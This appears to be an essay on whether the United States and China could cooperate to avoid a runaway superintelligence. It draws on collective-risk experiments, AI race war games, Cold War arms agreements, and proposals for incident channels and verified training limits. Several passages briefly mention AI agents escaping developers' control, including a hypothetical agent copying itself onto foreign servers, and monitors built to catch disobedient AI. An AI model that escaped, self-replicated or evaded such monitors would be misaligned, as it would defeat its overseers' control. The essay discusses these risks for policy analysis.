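Governments that fear a runaway AI could slow down together, or each could hurry to build a controllable one first. No government has yet faced that choice about superintelligence, but people have often faced losses that only joint restraint could prevent. Economists have recreated such situations with small groups in laboratories, and the American and Soviet governments were in one for about forty years.

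### Paying to avoid a common loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports the best-known experiment. In each group, six players started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all of it, depending on the group.

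A fair share of the target is €20. On average, each player would finish with the following amounts:

| Chance of losing everything | If all pay a fair share | If nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 |

At the highest risk, 90%, paying together has five times the expected payoff of not paying. But a player who expects the fund to fall short has no reason to contribute, so the game is a trust dilemma. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the 90% version, reports that only about half of the original groups reached the target even at that risk, and that most groups in the whole experiment failed. Players at 10% risk were better off keeping their money, so their failures are less troubling than those at 90%, where players failed despite knowing how likely the loss was and exactly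 how much money would prevent it.

Some later groups did better. In *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, groups contributed an average of about 122 tokens towards a target of 120, and almost the same when the players also faced a separate risk. Some groups may still have missed the target, since the average was only just above it.

*Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* extended the game to 28 days, with one round a day. Each day, six players who could not talk to one another received 100 points each and had to give up 300 between them to avoid a probable loss. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* compares a run from before Covid-19 with a later one. In the first run, players gave up about 51 points on average when the risk was 90%, but only about 48 when it was 60%. The fair share was 50, so the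 groups facing the lower risk fell just short on average, although reaching the target would still have left them better off. The pandemic made no clear difference, as the average contribution rose only from 49.6 to 50.4 points, which could easily be chance. This result does not support the idea that living through one disaster makes people cooperate against another, although players facing the higher risk were already giving enough and had little reason to give more.

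Communication seems to help rivals cooperate. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which software made three players pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. Once the players could choose, those who had kept their money still paid much less. Other groups could announce how much they intended to pay. These non-binding promises made success much more likely, because the richer players could signal that they would make up the difference and the poorer ones believed them. A state that was ahead in AI might have to make a similar promise before its rival accepted any limits.

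*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that determined free riders ignored what other players said. Communication helped mainly by encouraging cooperative players to keep contributing when the group had fallen behind.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The players in these games knew how much they had to pay. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when players don't know this. The experiment had forty groups of ten students. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost either €15 or a random amount between €10 and €20. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged how many chips they would buy, but they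 could break these pledges.

When the students knew that 150 chips would prevent a loss of €15, eight of ten groups prevented it. When they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, all ten did. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, none of the 20 groups avoided the loss. Sixteen bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four faced at least an 80% chance of it.

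When players know the threshold, each chip can decide whether they reach it. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and nine players have bought 135 between them. The tenth player can reach it by buying ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, for €6 in total. Leaving out one expensive chip would save that player €1 but lose them €15.

If the threshold could be any number from 100 to 200, an extra chip within that range reduces the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the buyer, and the chip also pays the usual 5 cents, so the buyer spends €1 to gain 20 cents, while the group as a whole gains €2. The uncertainty has therefore turned a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if everyone bought expensive chips, but each player does better by leaving the expense to the others.

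The same arithmetic shows how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. An expensive chip repays its buyer only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested several ranges and found that behaviour changed sharply around such a dividing line. The success rates below are those that Hurlstone and colleagues report for that experiment:

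| Possible threshold | Benefit of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the chip that completes the total | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

The students' promises also became less reliable. In the 2012 experiment, 98% of those who knew the threshold bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When the threshold was uncertain and the loss was fixed, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged. They also proposed higher targets than the other groups but bought about half as many chips, apparently hoping to persuade others to pay.

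### Whether a warning can restore cooperation

Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether learning more about the threshold partway through a game would help groups reach it. They had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six, with each person starting with $40. A group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132.

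Ninety percent of the groups that knew the threshold paid at least $120, compared with 30% of those that received no warning. The figure was 40% with the vague warning and 70% with the precise one, but with ten groups in each condition, even the difference between 30% and 70% could be chance. There is stronger evidence that the precise warning made people pay more in the later rounds. Even so, only 20% of the groups that received it paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe, which would have cost each player just $2 more than a fair share of $120.

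Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which groups cooperated more when they knew there was a dangerous threshold, even if its location was uncertain, than when there was none.

### What this implies for AI

Nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be before its developers could no longer control it. The first dangerous model might be the next one, or it might be ten generations away. Even if every laboratory accepts that a dangerous point exists, each can tell itself that one more model is probably safe, so it has a reason to leave restraint to the others. The attack on Hugging Face resembled the vague warning in the experiment. It showed that developers can lose control of AI agents, but gave little indication of how capable an AI would have to be to cause a catastrophe.

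The experiments also suggest that governments don't have to agree on exactly how bad a catastrophe would be. Uncertainty about the loss did no harm to cooperation in the 2012 experiment, although even the smallest possible loss was large enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Governments that agree an accident would be disastrous could therefore leave open whether it would kill millions of people or everyone. Agreeing on which systems are too dangerous to build would be more useful.

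AI might be different, partly because fewer players may be involved. With ten players, each receives only a tenth of the benefit from an extra chip. If two governments shared the same benefit, each would receive half and would have more reason to be cautious on its own. In this respect, an agreement between Washington and Beijing should be easier than one among ten equal powers.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, the players' chips were added together, so a generous player could make up for a stingy one. With AI, the least careful developer may determine the outcome for everyone. Even in the experiment, one person could ruin an agreement. The two groups that failed despite having full information each did so because a single member bought far fewer chips than promised.

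### What students cannot show

A student who keeps €20 for herself gains no power over the others, whereas a state that keeps developing AI while its rival stops may gain a great deal, including the ability to threaten that rival. These games test whether people will pay to avoid a shared loss. They provide little evidence about whether people will risk their independence to avoid one, because none of the games includes anything like military defeat.

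The players also know exactly how much the others have paid, whereas a state can hide a laboratory. They spend their own money and answer to nobody, but a president who accepts limits may face angry companies, generals and voters. The experiments therefore make cooperation between states look more likely than it is.

Other differences between these students and governments make the experiments look too discouraging. Governments employ scientists and diplomats, and they can negotiate for years. They can offer a reluctant state money or technology, or threaten it with sanctions. Most of the students had an hour or so and no way to punish anyone. The experiments are better evidence of how particular conditions, such as a known threshold, affect cooperation than of how likely two governments are to cooperate.

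Replacing the students with AI models does not solve the problem. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five language models play Milinski's game against copies of themselves. Four paid roughly a fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk and paying could only lose them money. Several correctly calculated which choice was more profitable but kept paying about the same amount. A researcher who simulated an international negotiation with such models might conclude that cooperation was easy, when the models were mostly paying regardless of the incentives.

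### Playing out an AI race

War games come closer to the real decision because players can spy, lie and attack. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams representing the United States, China and leading technology companies try to develop extremely powerful AI. The sessions ran between September 2020 and July 2024, and an independent interviewer then questioned the three main facilitators about what they had seen.

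In the games, cooperation was difficult and usually came only when governments took charge of their companies. Companies emphasised safety when they spoke to governments but often neglected it internally. Even after teams agreed to slow down, they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. Players stole models or research secrets in almost all of the games. Teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, but when one side fell behind, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system.

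Good outcomes nearly always required rivals to coordinate. The facilitators came to believe that a successful agreement had to guarantee the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. With such a guarantee, they became more willing to accept China winning the race. This fits the trust dilemma, in which losing matters less if the winner cannot dictate to the loser. It also suggests that Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference was the right kind of offer, even if China would struggle to believe it.

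This account relies on the recollections of three people who helped design the game, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Players who arrive expecting a dangerous race may be more likely to produce one. The facilitators also noticed that Americans struggled to switch between playing a president of one party and a president of the other, which makes it doubtful that the players could portray Chinese leaders accurately. But the exercises Abecassis described, in which players sabotaged each other and kept developing AI, followed a similar pattern. Both sets of games show ways an agreement could fail, but they don't establish how often agreements would fail.

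### Three agreements that rivals kept

Governments have cooperated against shared dangers, sometimes soon after a frightening experience. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could take many hours to transmit, translate and decode. At the end, Moscow broadcast Khrushchev's decision on the radio to save time. Eight months later, in June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct "hotline" between their capitals. It carried written messages over a pair of teleprinter links, because writing is harder to misunderstand than a telephone call.

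The hotline was useful because neither side wanted the other to misread its movements. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson sent aircraft to investigate and used the hotline to tell Moscow what they were doing. The hotline cost little and required neither side to give up weapons. Each government could test whether the line worked, although nothing forced either to tell the truth. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in 2026 has a similar purpose.

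A second agreement followed in September 1971. Each side promised to improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each also promised to tell the other immediately if an unexplained incident might lead to a nuclear explosion, or if its warning systems detected unidentified objects and this could create a risk of war. The promise about warning systems addressed the kind of false alarm Gromyko had described. Each side also agreed to give advance notice of missile tests that would go beyond its own territory toward the other.

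American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, spreading radioactive material but causing no nuclear explosion. The superpowers could see each other's missile tests on radar, but they had no way to inspect each other's safeguards. They accepted this because each wanted good safeguards anyway, since a state that secretly neglected the locks on its weapons would mostly endanger itself.

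The third agreement, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, followed a disaster that the Soviet government had tried to keep quiet. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Moscow announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear power station had noticed unusual radioactivity that day. Governments had adopted the convention by late September. It requires a country to warn others promptly if an accident on its territory may spread dangerous radiation to them, and to say when and where the accident happened. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed it.

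A country that tries to hide a large reactor accident will probably fail, because radiation detectors abroad will pick up the fallout. Warning its neighbours therefore causes it some embarrassment that it could not have avoided for long. The convention also contains no rules on compensation, so sending a warning does not commit a government to paying for the damage.

Shared danger has not made governments fully open. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive form of ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had occurred there. The amounts were small and harmless to people in Europe, which made it easier to say nothing. The breach in Australia suggests that an AI accident might be easier to hide than either of these.

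### Two attempts that failed

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous activities, from mining uranium to processing it, and would inspect the rest. No country could use its veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

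The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed, with the bombs banned and destroyed before any inspections. It also refused to give up its veto. That December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not succeed without Soviet support. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

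Both governments knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki how dangerous the weapon was, but they still disagreed. The Americans feared giving up a monopoly and then discovering a hidden Soviet bomb. The Soviets feared giving up their own programme, and opening their country to inspectors, while the Americans still had bombs. Whichever side moved first would be vulnerable to the other. Rendall and colleagues expect some of the same obstacles to face current proposals to concentrate advanced AI research in an international monopoly modelled on Baruch's plan. Aschenbrenner's plan also has the problem of who moves first, since the leader would keep its advantage until the others had accepted its rules.

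Rivals agreed to ban biological weapons, but the Soviet Union broke the agreement. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. It bans developing and stockpiling such weapons but did not set up inspections. After signing it, the Soviet Union greatly expanded a secret programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation.

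The danger was shared because a contagious disease could return to the country that released it. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the leak did not start an epidemic, but it was a warning that a weapon could kill the citizens of the country making it. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the weapons programme continued. President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

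This case gives reason to doubt that an AI accident would make governments careful. Soviet officials could hide the cause, and the victims had no power to end the programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The treaty gave neither side a good way to correct such a belief.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Was the danger shared? | Had people seen it? | Could rivals check compliance? | What did restraint cost? |
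|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes, a war by misunderstanding | Nearly, in Cuba | They could test the line but not the honesty of messages | Almost nothing |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Yes, an accidental war | Only in smaller accidents | Partly | Very little |
| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | Yes, though unequally | Yes, at Chernobyl | Yes, after a large release | Some embarrassment |
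| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Potentially, but only one side had the bomb | Yes, in Japan | Only with very intrusive inspections | The American monopoly and the Soviet chance to match it |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Partly | Yes, in a limited form | Hardly at all | A class of weapons that both had made |

Cooperation depended more on what each side had to give up or risk than on how clearly people had seen the danger. People had seen more of the atomic bomb in 1946 than of an accidental nuclear war in 1971, yet the attempt at agreement failed in 1946 and succeeded in 1971. The three successful agreements called for governments to send messages and improve their safeguards. Neither superpower had to give up a weapon, and neither would have been left defenseless if the other had cheated.

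Biological weapons added little to the superpowers' nuclear arsenals, and Nixon gave them up before any treaty required it. The Soviet Union still cheated, partly because cheating was hard to detect, so how much a ban requires countries to give up does not fully explain whether they comply. Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections have worked when the forbidden project was easy to distinguish from civilian activity and was not part of the wider economy. Biological weapons did not meet these conditions, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would meet them. A vast training run may well stand out today, but companies use the same chips and many of the same methods for ordinary products, so AI is more like biology in this respect than they suggest.

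Efforts to protect the ozone layer show that governments can sometimes agree to more expensive measures. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals responsible. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute much of its success to restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out. A country will want to join if enough others do and losing trade with them would cost it more than it gains by free riding. The protocol therefore relied on more than fear of a shared loss. Substitutes for the chemicals also became available, whereas a government that wants a decisive advantage from superintelligence may see no substitute for it.

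Five or six famous cases cannot show how often shared danger leads to cooperation, because nobody keeps a list of the agreements that governments expected to fail and so never proposed.

### Why governments neglect threats to everyone

Sears's explanation, that great powers neglect a common danger when they fear each other more, fits the two failures well. In 1946 the balance of power was changing quickly because one country had the bomb and the other was working hard to get it. Domestic groups mattered in the Soviet biological programme, which employed thousands of people who had reason to keep it going. Beliefs also mattered, if Alibek was right about what his colleagues assumed.

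Governments can also get used to a danger. Rendall and colleagues draw on Rendall's 2026 article *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, which takes lessons from the history of the bomb. "Macrosecuritisation" means treating a danger to all humanity as an emergency that comes before ordinary rivalry. "Lock-in" happens when a society comes to depend on a technology and finds it hard to give up. Rendall and colleagues consider nuclear deterrence almost certain to fail eventually, whatever governments have come to assume. If the chance of a nuclear war were only 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63%.

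AI could follow the same course. Once companies, hospitals and armies rely on advanced systems, switching them off will become more disruptive each year, and every year without a catastrophe will make the warnings less convincing. The best time for an agreement that demands sacrifices may therefore be soon after a serious accident but before dependence has grown too far. Governments negotiated the Chernobyl convention within five months of the accident, but they agreed only to warn each other of accidents, not to restrict reactors.

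### Whether the successes depended on deterrence

The hotline and the 1971 agreement are imperfect examples of cooperation based on a common loss, because much of the loss both sides feared would have come from retaliation. If an American missile had gone off course and destroyed a Soviet city, the greatest danger to Americans would have been the Soviet response. Mutual deterrence made each side's accidents dangerous to itself as well as to the other, which gave both a reason to prevent them. A state that expects an AI accident to do most of its damage abroad has less of this incentive to prevent one.

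Deterrence probably also made cooperation safer. By 1971, each superpower had a second-strike capability, so it could admit to an accident or share a safety device without worrying that its rival would use the information to conquer it. Neither had this protection when Baruch presented his plan, and the weaker side refused limits that might have left it permanently behind. But deterrence did not ensure honesty, since it was in place throughout the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

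Some cooperation needed no threat of retaliation. In 1958, the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, and it later supplied large amounts of vaccine. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, led the campaign at the World Health Organization for about a decade, and in 1980 the organisation declared the disease eradicated. The United States and the Soviet Union both gained wherever the disease disappeared, and neither lost military power by helping. But Soviet scientists were also developing smallpox as a weapon. Their government could see the virus as both a shared danger and a weapon against its rivals, and a government today may see AI the same way.

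The Chernobyl convention also worked without deterrence. Fallout harms people whether or not anyone retaliates, and many of the countries that joined had no nuclear weapons. The convention supports the idea that a shared loss can persuade rivals to warn each other. There is much less historical evidence that a shared loss can persuade them to give up a technology that might determine which of them is stronger.

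If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents will survive advanced AI, Washington and Beijing are in a position more like that of Washington and Moscow in 1971, when a rival's accident was frightening but its technical lead was not fatal. If AI came to threaten their submarines and missiles, their position would be closer to that of 1946. Each would then have more reason to fear the other's AI and less reason to give up its own first.

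## Safety agreements that a common loss could sustain

Even in 1971, when neither superpower had to fear a disarming strike, the two mostly promised each other things that both wanted to do anyway. Two governments that fear a runaway AI could start the same way and move on to promises that require them to give up more. The table lists five possible agreements, beginning with the one that requires the least of a rival.

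| Agreement | What a cheat could gain | What the other side must check | Would a common loss be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about incidents | Less embarrassment, or an excuse for an attack | Whether warnings are true and complete | Probably, if the AI is still spreading |
| Exchange of testing practice | The rival's methods in return for very little | Hardly anything | Yes, without the most sensitive tests |
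| Shared safety research | More dependable weapons | Whether the results are genuine | Only for some research |
| Human control of nuclear and other military decisions | Speed | Software and command procedures | Perhaps for nuclear weapons |
| Verified limits on training | Possibly a decisive advantage | Chips, data centres and training runs | Probably not |

### Warning each other

If an AI agent escaped from a company's laboratory in California and copied itself onto servers in Shanghai, American engineers might know how to recognise the copies, but only people in China could get at the machines. The company would tell the American government, which would send the Chinese government the addresses of the affected servers and whatever it knew about stopping the agent. The United States would have a selfish reason to help, since the copies could spread back there.

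The message would also have to convince Chinese officials that they were not under attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government could assure the other of this if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. An assurance alone would prove little, because a government that had planned the attack could send one too. Handing over records of what the agent had done and a way to shut it down would be more convincing, because a real attacker would not want to give these up. Chinese investigators could compare the records with their own.

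A government could cheat by staying silent. It would avoid embarrassment, and it might protect a software flaw that its own spies were using. The other side can check only the warnings it receives. Common loss is a good reason to report an AI that is still spreading, because the government reporting it needs help. It is a much weaker reason to report a completed data theft that harmed only the victim, like the one in Australia.

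The two governments would also have to agree on what to report. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests a common definition of an AI incident, with rules on how serious an incident must be to report and who should be told what about it. Existing databases rely on news articles, so they miss whatever companies keep private. But if the reporting threshold is too low, officials will overlook important warnings among trivial ones.

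### Comparing how to test a model

Companies test their most advanced models before release to find out what they can do. Rival countries could compare ways to keep an agent under test off the real internet, or to make sure that the test questions were not in a model's training data, which would inflate its score. Each country could try the other's methods on its own models. A government that listened and said little would gain some advice, but its rival would hardly be worse off and might be safer.

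Some tests are more sensitive. To learn the worst a model can do, testers look for ways to improve its performance, and developers can use the same methods to make the model better. For example, Bucknall and colleagues note that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. A good test of whether an AI can help make a biological weapon would also help someone trying to build such an AI, because it would show how close they were. A realistic test of attacks on an electricity grid might reveal how to attack the real one.

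For these reasons, Bucknall and colleagues consider joint work on evaluations harder than agreement on protocols, which are written procedures that mostly record what both sides already know. Protocols also cause disputes, because governments and companies often try to write international standards in their own favour. According to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke in May 2026 of putting "US best practices, US values" into AI models and rolling them out to the world. Chinese officials were unlikely to find that attractive.

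A common loss is probably enough to sustain an agreement to exchange ordinary testing methods, because a country that tests its models better is safer whatever its rival does. But such an agreement would not commit either side to holding back a model that failed the tests.

### Safety research that improves weapons

Research into controlling AI is harder to share because an AI that follows orders more reliably is also a better weapon. Suppose an AI agent needs 20 steps to attack a foreign network and carries out each step as its commander intended 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole attack as intended only about 36% of the time. A safety method that raised the success rate for each step to 99% would raise the rate for the whole attack to about 82%. The same improvement would make accidents less likely, which is why a rival might be willing to share the method.

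Bucknall and colleagues cite a real example in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It makes models safer and also more capable. They list four risks in sharing safety work with a rival:

- The work may advance the most powerful AI everywhere, including its harmful abilities.
- It may help the rival more than it helps the country sharing it.
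- It may expose secrets about other things, such as a country's power grid or weapons.
- It may give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in a tool that both use.

These problems mostly didn't apply to the locks on nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough that Americans could describe them without revealing anything sensitive about the bomb. Some AI research may be similar. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could jointly evaluate the systems that monitor and restrain an AI without the same risk of advancing each other's strategic capabilities. A joint review of published research is safer still. For example, the US and China were among 30 countries that contributed to an international report on AI safety in 2024.

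Jointly built equipment is riskier. A shared computing centre for safety experiments would let scientists from both countries check each other's results, but someone could also use it to develop a dangerous model. Even ordinary academic cooperation can greatly affect what AI can do. American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2015 a team at Microsoft's laboratory in China introduced deep residual nets, a network design that greatly advanced the field.

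Better safety methods could also weaken the motive for restraint. In the earlier illustration, if shared research cut the risks from 30% and 40% to 10% and 20%, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma and both states would race. They would be better off than if they had raced with the old methods, but worse off than if they had both held back. Sharing research is therefore worthwhile if the race will happen anyway. Sharing could do harm if the two governments were close to an agreement, but keeping AI dangerous in the hope of scaring them into signing would be reckless.

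A rival can repeat an experiment to check that a result is genuine, but nobody can check how a foreign army uses that result. A common loss should therefore sustain agreements to share reviews and methods for catching a disobedient AI, but probably not agreements to share the methods that most improve obedience.

### Keeping people in charge of weapons

Two nuclear powers could promise that only a person will decide to launch a nuclear weapon. A government that broke this promise could respond faster, and could still retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. But if its submarines could retaliate later, automating the decision would gain it little and could start a war by mistake. Each side therefore has good reason to keep the promise, even though neither can inspect the other's launch procedures. Part of that reason is fear of retaliation, as it was with the nuclear agreements of the Cold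 War.

A wider promise to leave all major military decisions to people would be much harder to keep. A drone that needs a person's permission to fire becomes useless if the enemy jams its radio link, while one that can act alone keeps fighting. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Inspectors could not tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for permission, and an army could change the software overnight.

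Such a promise is also easy to keep in name only. An officer with fifteen seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by an AI is involved in the decision but may not control it. Liao warns that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

### Limiting and checking training

Of the five agreements, only limits on training would directly stop a state from building a more dangerous AI. The two governments might ban any training run above a certain amount of computing power, declare their large data centres, and let inspectors check them. A state might gain a decisive advantage by cheating, or believe it would, so a common loss would rarely sustain such limits without verification.

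Inspectors would have to check that declared data centres obey the limit and that there are no secret ones. The first task doesn't require knowing how a model works. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish verifying a claim from uncovering new information. An inspector might confirm that a company used no more computing power than it declared, or that it trained a model on a particular set of data, without asking what else the company knows. For claims about training data, Bucknall and colleagues cite a method by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud. The developer saves copies of the model throughout training, and inspectors repeat short stretches to see whether training from one copy produces the next. If a developer had falsified 50 of 1,000 stretches, inspectors who repeated 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

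But the data and the saved copies are what a company most wants to protect. Even inspectors who only walked through a data centre could learn about its hardware, weaknesses and security systems. A hostile government could use this knowledge to steal a model or plan sabotage.

The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another, dealt with a similar problem by limiting what the planes could record to what certified sensors of an agreed resolution could capture. The country being flown over could inspect the plane before the flight or supply its own plane. For AI, the two governments might install sealed devices that report only whether a data centre has stayed within the limit. Researchers are also working on cryptographic methods that would prove a claim without revealing the data behind it.

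Anyone who helps design such a device could hide a flaw in it and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose publishing the designs and paying large rewards to people who find flaws. The devices would also have to resist physical tampering, and inspectors would need other checks, such as spot checks on chip shipments, in case the devices failed. Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for verifying how computing hardware is used are still at an early stage. Methods that try to prove a model will behave safely are even less developed and do not yet work for language models.

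Secret data centres are harder to deal with. Suppose a country has 2 million advanced chips, each capable of 400 trillion useful calculations a second, and inspectors can account for 98% of them. The missing 40,000 chips could carry out a forbidden training run of 10²⁶ calculations in about ten weeks, though the country would still have to hide the building and its electricity supply, and inspectors might detect either. The limit on training runs would also need regular revision. If better algorithms halved every year the computing power needed to train a given model, a limit that was safe when the governments agreed to it would soon allow much more dangerous systems.

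Rivals can work on verification before they agree on any limits. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped later arms control talks. A similar experiment for AI would let each side see whether verification devices worked and how much information they revealed. Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research one of the more suitable areas for cooperation, because it is unlikely to make AI more powerful and both sides are more likely to trust a method they developed together. That makes the research easier than inspections, which would expose each side's laboratories to its rival.

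### Promises that depend on the other side

Each government would take less risk if it made its restraint conditional. It could say, "We will stop training models above this limit on 1 March if you do the same, and start again if you do not." A government gives up almost nothing by making this offer, because it binds nobody until the other side accepts. If both governments prefer mutual restraint to racing, as in a trust dilemma, the offer avoids the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan, which was that one side had to go first. A government that would rather win the race might accept the offer and then cheat.

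The conditions must be ones that both governments can check, such as "if inspectors find no undeclared data centre using more than 50 megawatts". A broader condition, such as "if China stops seeking dominance", would not work, because Americans could always doubt that it had been met.

Verification helps partly by raising confidence. In the earlier illustration, a state needed to be 69% confident that its rival would hold back. Suppose the state starts 50% confident, and an inspection would detect cheating 80% of the time and never produce a false alarm. After a clean inspection, its confidence rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%, which is enough. If it had started at 30%, a clean inspection would raise its confidence only to 68%, just below the 69% it needs. A second inspection would help a good deal if it covered different places, but not if the same hidden site would escape both.

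Catching violations quickly also reduces how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back. In the illustration, a state that held back while its rival raced scored 0.14, against 0.36 if both raced. If inspectors caught the rival early enough for the honest state to rejoin the race without falling far behind, the honest state might score 0.30 instead, and would need only about 38% confidence. The rival would also gain less from cheating, because the honest state would soon be racing too. States could back up inspections by threatening to sabotage any project that broke the agreement.

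Two governments could also take smaller steps, such as exchanging lists of data centres, then admitting inspectors to a few of them, then pausing the largest training runs for a month. Neither could lose much at any one step. However, a government that intended to cheat at the end would have good reason to comply at first, so the early steps provide less reassurance than they seem to.

A conditional promise can also collapse by mistake. If inspectors had a 5% chance each year of wrongly finding a violation, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one false accusation within ten years. The agreement should therefore give the accused government time to explain itself and admit more inspectors before the other government resumes training. That time has to be short, or a government that really was cheating would use it to pull ahead.

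### From San Francisco to Washington

The United States and China have so far made only the easier kinds of agreement. Their official talks on AI go back to a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023, according to a history by Fudan University in Shanghai. At the first round, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegates showed little interest in runaway AI, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

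The two presidents went further in Lima that November. The White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary echoed this, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The agreement is firmer than most of what followed because both governments put it in writing, but it is narrow. Under the White House's wording, an AI could still interpret the radar data and advise a president that an attack had begun. Bucknall and colleagues describe it more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems.

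AI came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman spoke more generally of "constructive exchanges" and a formal dialogue to come, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). A Council on Foreign Relations commentary pointed out that the Board of Trade the two governments also planned seemed to leave out AI and advanced chips. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the next talks would be the first US-China dialogue on AI under Trump.

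Those talks took place in New York just before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to The Tribune's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the American fact sheet on the Washington summit announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry's written account announced the same dialogue and channel.

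The White House said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. The wording is mostly a matter of Trump's taste, but it could cause confusion in an agreement. A limit on "super intelligence" could cover every chatbot if the term is read in Trump's sense, whereas in the usual sense it would cover only systems that do not yet exist.

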